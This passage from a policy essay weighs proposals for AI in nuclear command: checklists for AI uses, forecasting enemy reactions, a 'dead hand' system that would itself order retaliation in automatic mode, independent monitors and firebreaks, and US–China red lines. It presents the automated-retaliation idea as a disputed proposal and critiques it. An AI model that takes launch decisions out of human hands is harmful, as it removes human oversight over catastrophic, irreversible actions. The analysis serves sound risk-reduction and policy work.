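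| Ground truth | Yes, a technician can inspect the part | For false alarms, but never yet for a real attack | No |
| Separability | Yes, staff can go back to fixed schedules | Only if officers still see the raw feeds | Only if staff still prepare options themselves |
| Means of limiting failure | Yes, inspections and spares | Other sensors, if they are independent | Advisers can object before a launch, but nobody can recall a missile afterwards |

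Predictive maintenance passes easily, but its stakes are low only if there is a cap on how many weapons one recommendation can affect. A wrong forecast about a single bearing wastes a spare part, but a program that wrongly flagged the same part as faulty on every submarine could put much of the fleet out of service.

Lin judged in his slides that people would have enough time to review AI output in situation monitoring, which is fair for a program that follows troop movements. Early-warning fusion does worse on review time, because in Blair's timeline the missile-warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite data and their assessment. A fusion program can pass on both separability and limiting failure if it runs beside the raw feeds and officers keep reading them, but it fails both if it replaces the feeds.

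Advice on courses of action fails mainly because nobody can find out what would have happened under the options a president rejected. Timing also matters, because software that could reasonably help planners in peacetime could be dangerous to consult once missiles are in the air. Lin gave planning, which staff do before a conflict, about five out of six.

Counting the conditions a program meets can mislead, because they measure different things and Lin knows of no common scale for them. A program that meets four conditions but could help start a war is not safer than one that meets three and can only delay a repair. Lin describes the checklist as the start of a discussion. It may be most useful for showing designers what they can change. In missile warning, for example, they can keep the raw feeds on the screen, even though they can't lower the stakes.

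Every condition on the list would also be a sensible test for a rule-based program, which supports Lin's view that AI doesn't need a doctrine of its own. But checking a program's results and being able to switch it off matter more when nobody can read its rules.

### Forecasting an enemy's reaction

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues for using AI to predict how an enemy would react, the job that scored worst. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects any role for AI in deciding to use nuclear weapons. But planners constantly have to guess at enemy reactions in situations with almost no precedent, and he argues that if AI can do this better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

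His example is an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

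Peters made up these figures, which together put the chance of a nuclear response to an attack at 12 per cent. If a campaign involved five such attacks and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear response would be about 47 per cent (1 − 0.88⁵). If the true chance per attack were 1 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent. A president might well accept a 5 per cent risk but refuse a 47 per cent one, so the decision could depend on the accuracy of the estimate, and there is no record of past nuclear responses to check it against.

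Analysts could test a model's forecasts on sanctions, border clashes and conventional strikes. Good results would be a reason to take the model seriously, but they wouldn't show that it could predict a leader's first use of nuclear weapons. In the experiments with language models, recommendations changed with the country named and, for some models, with the language of the prompt. Planners might get more from a program that listed reactions they had overlooked without assigning probabilities to them.

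AI could also help by assembling facts that people can check. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States had a photograph of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the two until January 1963. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, which probably had nuclear warheads on it. A program that matched the photographs could have given them a strong reason to hold back, and an analyst could have checked the match by looking at the two pictures.

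### A "dead hand" for the United States

The boldest proposal would have AI retaliate using responses the president had chosen in advance. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made it in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, arguing that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give orders. Their AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. It would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system waits for nuclear explosions.

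Lowther and McGiffin listed three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place missiles so close to its rivals that they too would run short of time and agree to negotiate. They cared more that the government recognised the problem than which option it chose.

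*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, returns to the idea and describes a system with two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response he had chosen in advance for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy he had done so. Several differently designed algorithms would carry out each function, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

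O'Brien disputed the premise. He wrote that hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track than ICBMs but slower over long distances, so they give leaders more warning time. Submarine-launched cruise missiles already threatened Washington during the Cold War. Stealth is in any case a poor argument for automation, because a program can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

He also doubted that software could handle the data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, though they conceded that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien pointed out that a Go program always has the position of every stone, while in a war an enemy would feed false data to the sensors and destroy some of the communication links. Even the much better AI developed since 2019 can't recover data that never arrived.

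*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Horowitz's objections, which include the familiar problems of simulated training data and automation bias. He also thought that a country with secure second-strike forces could tolerate having less time, because it could always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first has already happened. That is true, but retaliating sooner wouldn't stop the warheads already on their way.

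Requiring the algorithms to agree would prevent some errors, but not those with a common cause, such as a faulty sensor. When the algorithms disagreed, a person would have to decide in whatever time was left, which is the situation the system is supposed to prevent.

The best part of the plan is the rehearsal, which needs no AI. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises. A president who had worked through a dozen scenarios with advisers would be better prepared for a real warning. O'Brien's alternatives are similarly modest: mobile command posts, midair refuelling for the next Air Force One, and letters of last resort on submarines, as Britain has.

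Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin could agree, since in their scheme the president decides in advance. But the president would be deciding about an imagined attack, and in automatic mode a computer would determine whether that attack had begun.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Two rivals that both feared such systems might agree not to build them, but Lin considers agreements of this kind fundamentally unverifiable. Satellites can detect silo construction and missile tests, but AI work happens indoors. Inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the computer's purpose. Arms control experts check physical measurements against objective standards, and AI has no equivalent yet. Lin also finds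 that Russians and Westerners mean very different things by AI, so the two sides might not even agree on what an agreement would cover.

His argument is strongest for AI that tracks an enemy's missiles and submarines. Each side would gain a military advantage by cheating, and the same software has civilian uses that neither would give up. The argument is weaker for a promise to keep officers in the warning process. A government has its own reasons to avoid launching by mistake, so it might keep that promise even if nobody could check. But Horowitz notes that a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may think an automatic trigger is worth the risk, and that state would be the least willing to sign.

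Horowitz suggests confidence-building measures, which are less demanding of rivals than arms control. One example is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two navies notified each other of certain movements and exchanged information, which by his account slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Governments could likewise tell each other about autonomous systems they have deployed. This would work best in peacetime. Sharing information would also carry a risk, because information that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it a better weapon.

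States could also limit weapons that satellites can see, since governments would detect a forbidden missile test much more easily than forbidden software. Lin's slides mention bans on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons that strike the ground from space and on submarine-launched missiles that fly a low, fast path to their targets. Such limits would give leaders more time to respond to a warning and less reason to delegate the response to software.

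### Comparing the remedies

The proposals differ in how they would work, what they would cost and whether a rival could check them.

| Remedy | How it would reduce risk | Main cost | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing surety rules | Prevent accidental or unauthorised launch | Already in force, but no help against a mistaken order | No |
| Limits by function | Keep learned software out of the riskiest jobs | Some useful tools | No |
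| Fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Independent experts look for faults before they cause harm | Staff, time and access to secrets | Only that a review took place |
| Numerical ceiling on accidental launch | Designers must show that the risk is low enough | Long analysis that may give false comfort | No |
| Automated firebreaks | Equipment keeps a tool out of a new job until someone approves it | Delay, and some blocks in error | No |
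| Moratorium on new uses | Gives engineers time to develop better tests | Postpones tools that might expose false alarms | No |
| US–China red lines and hotline | Forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear command and let governments explain accidents | Some freedom of action | The hotline, but not the red lines |
| Ending launch on warning | Leaders no longer have to act before warheads arrive | Missiles lost in their silos, or expensive replacements | Not a promise, but yes if a state removes its silos |

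Most of these a government can adopt alone, so a rival's inability to check matters only if the aim is to reassure that rival.

The main choice is who reviews AI in nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* would have STRATCOM, the nuclear security agency and three Pentagon offices write a common method for assessing AI. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it, testing software together with its operators, including when they were tired, distracted or under pressure. Such testing is a good idea, but STRATCOM would be judging systems it runs and wants. The reviews the Nuclear Threat Initiative has in mind are independent, which makes them slower to arrange and more likely to produce unwelcome findings.

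Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example one in ten million a year. The idea comes from nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such risks with an event tree, in which they start from a fault and work out the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it.

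The hypothetical warning program raises one false alarm every two years, so it would stay under the ceiling only if its safeguards all failed together less than once in five million alarms. Three independent safeguards that each failed once in 200 alarms would be enough, because all three would fail together only once in eight million. But if a single cause defeated all of them once in 10,000 alarms, the risk would be about 500 times the ceiling. Nobody could verify the failure rate by observation, since five million alarms would take ten million years.

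Saltini and Pan admit that this method is poorly suited to human and organisational failures, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The event tree is probably more useful than the ceiling, since even rough figures can show that engineers should look for shared causes of failure before they add a fourth safeguard. Saltini and Pan also object that rules about AI are hard to verify, but a rival couldn't verify a probability either.

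The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the February meeting recommends "firebreaks" to stop AI tools from gradually being put to riskier uses. Each new use would need a fresh review, new tests and official approval. Suppose a maintenance program gives each missile a reliability score. Planners start using the scores to assign targets, and later a decision program uses them to rank strike options. AI would then be recommending strikes without anyone having decided that it should. Lin expects this kind of gradual expansion because managers of individual programmes are more likely than senior policymakers to introduce AI.

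Equipment could enforce the same rule automatically, for example by refusing to pass a program's output to any system not on an approved list. Lin's slides include a related safeguard, an independent monitor that intervenes in a few dangerous and easily recognised situations. Such a monitor should follow written rules simple enough for an engineer to test completely. It could still block useful information in a crisis, and after a few such failures officers would be tempted to leave the override on.

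A general moratorium on AI in nuclear systems would be hard to define, since NORAD's Pathfinder arguably uses machine learning already, and it would stop harmless maintenance tools along with dangerous ones. It would also prolong reliance on the present system, which has false alarms too. A pause on specific uses, such as AI that recommends nuclear options during a crisis, would have much smaller drawbacks and would cover the uses that engineers are furthest from being able to test.

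Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for AI safeguards shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang would forbid AI to attack such systems on its own or to decide on nuclear use. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy.

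The red lines and the hotline depend on each other. Once both sides had promised that only people would order such attacks, the victim of an intrusion might be quicker to conclude that a person had ordered it. If the other government's software had malfunctioned, that government would need a fast and believable way to explain this.

China's record with the existing military hotline is discouraging. Its officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. The incident channel that Trump and Xi later agreed on could face the same delay. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also says that the next phase of talks can't reasonably be expected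 to produce agreed red lines. The definition may be the most achievable part, since the two sides can discuss it without giving up any weapons.

**Ending launch on warning** would guard against false alarms from any source, including a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds or a machine-learning program. Lin notes that a state could end its need to launch on warning by giving up forces vulnerable to a first strike, such as missiles in silos, though he takes no position on whether the United States should.

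If the United States ended launch on warning but kept its missiles in silos, it would have to accept losing many of them in a real attack. Lowther and McGiffin suggested missiles that move by road and rail, which would have meant a radical change to a modernisation plan then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Ending launch on warning would also do little about AI in conventional targeting or in advice during a regional war, where leaders already have hours or days to decide.

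A rival would have reason to doubt an announcement, because officers could restore the old plans without any visible change. It could believe that the silos had been removed, because it could check by satellite.
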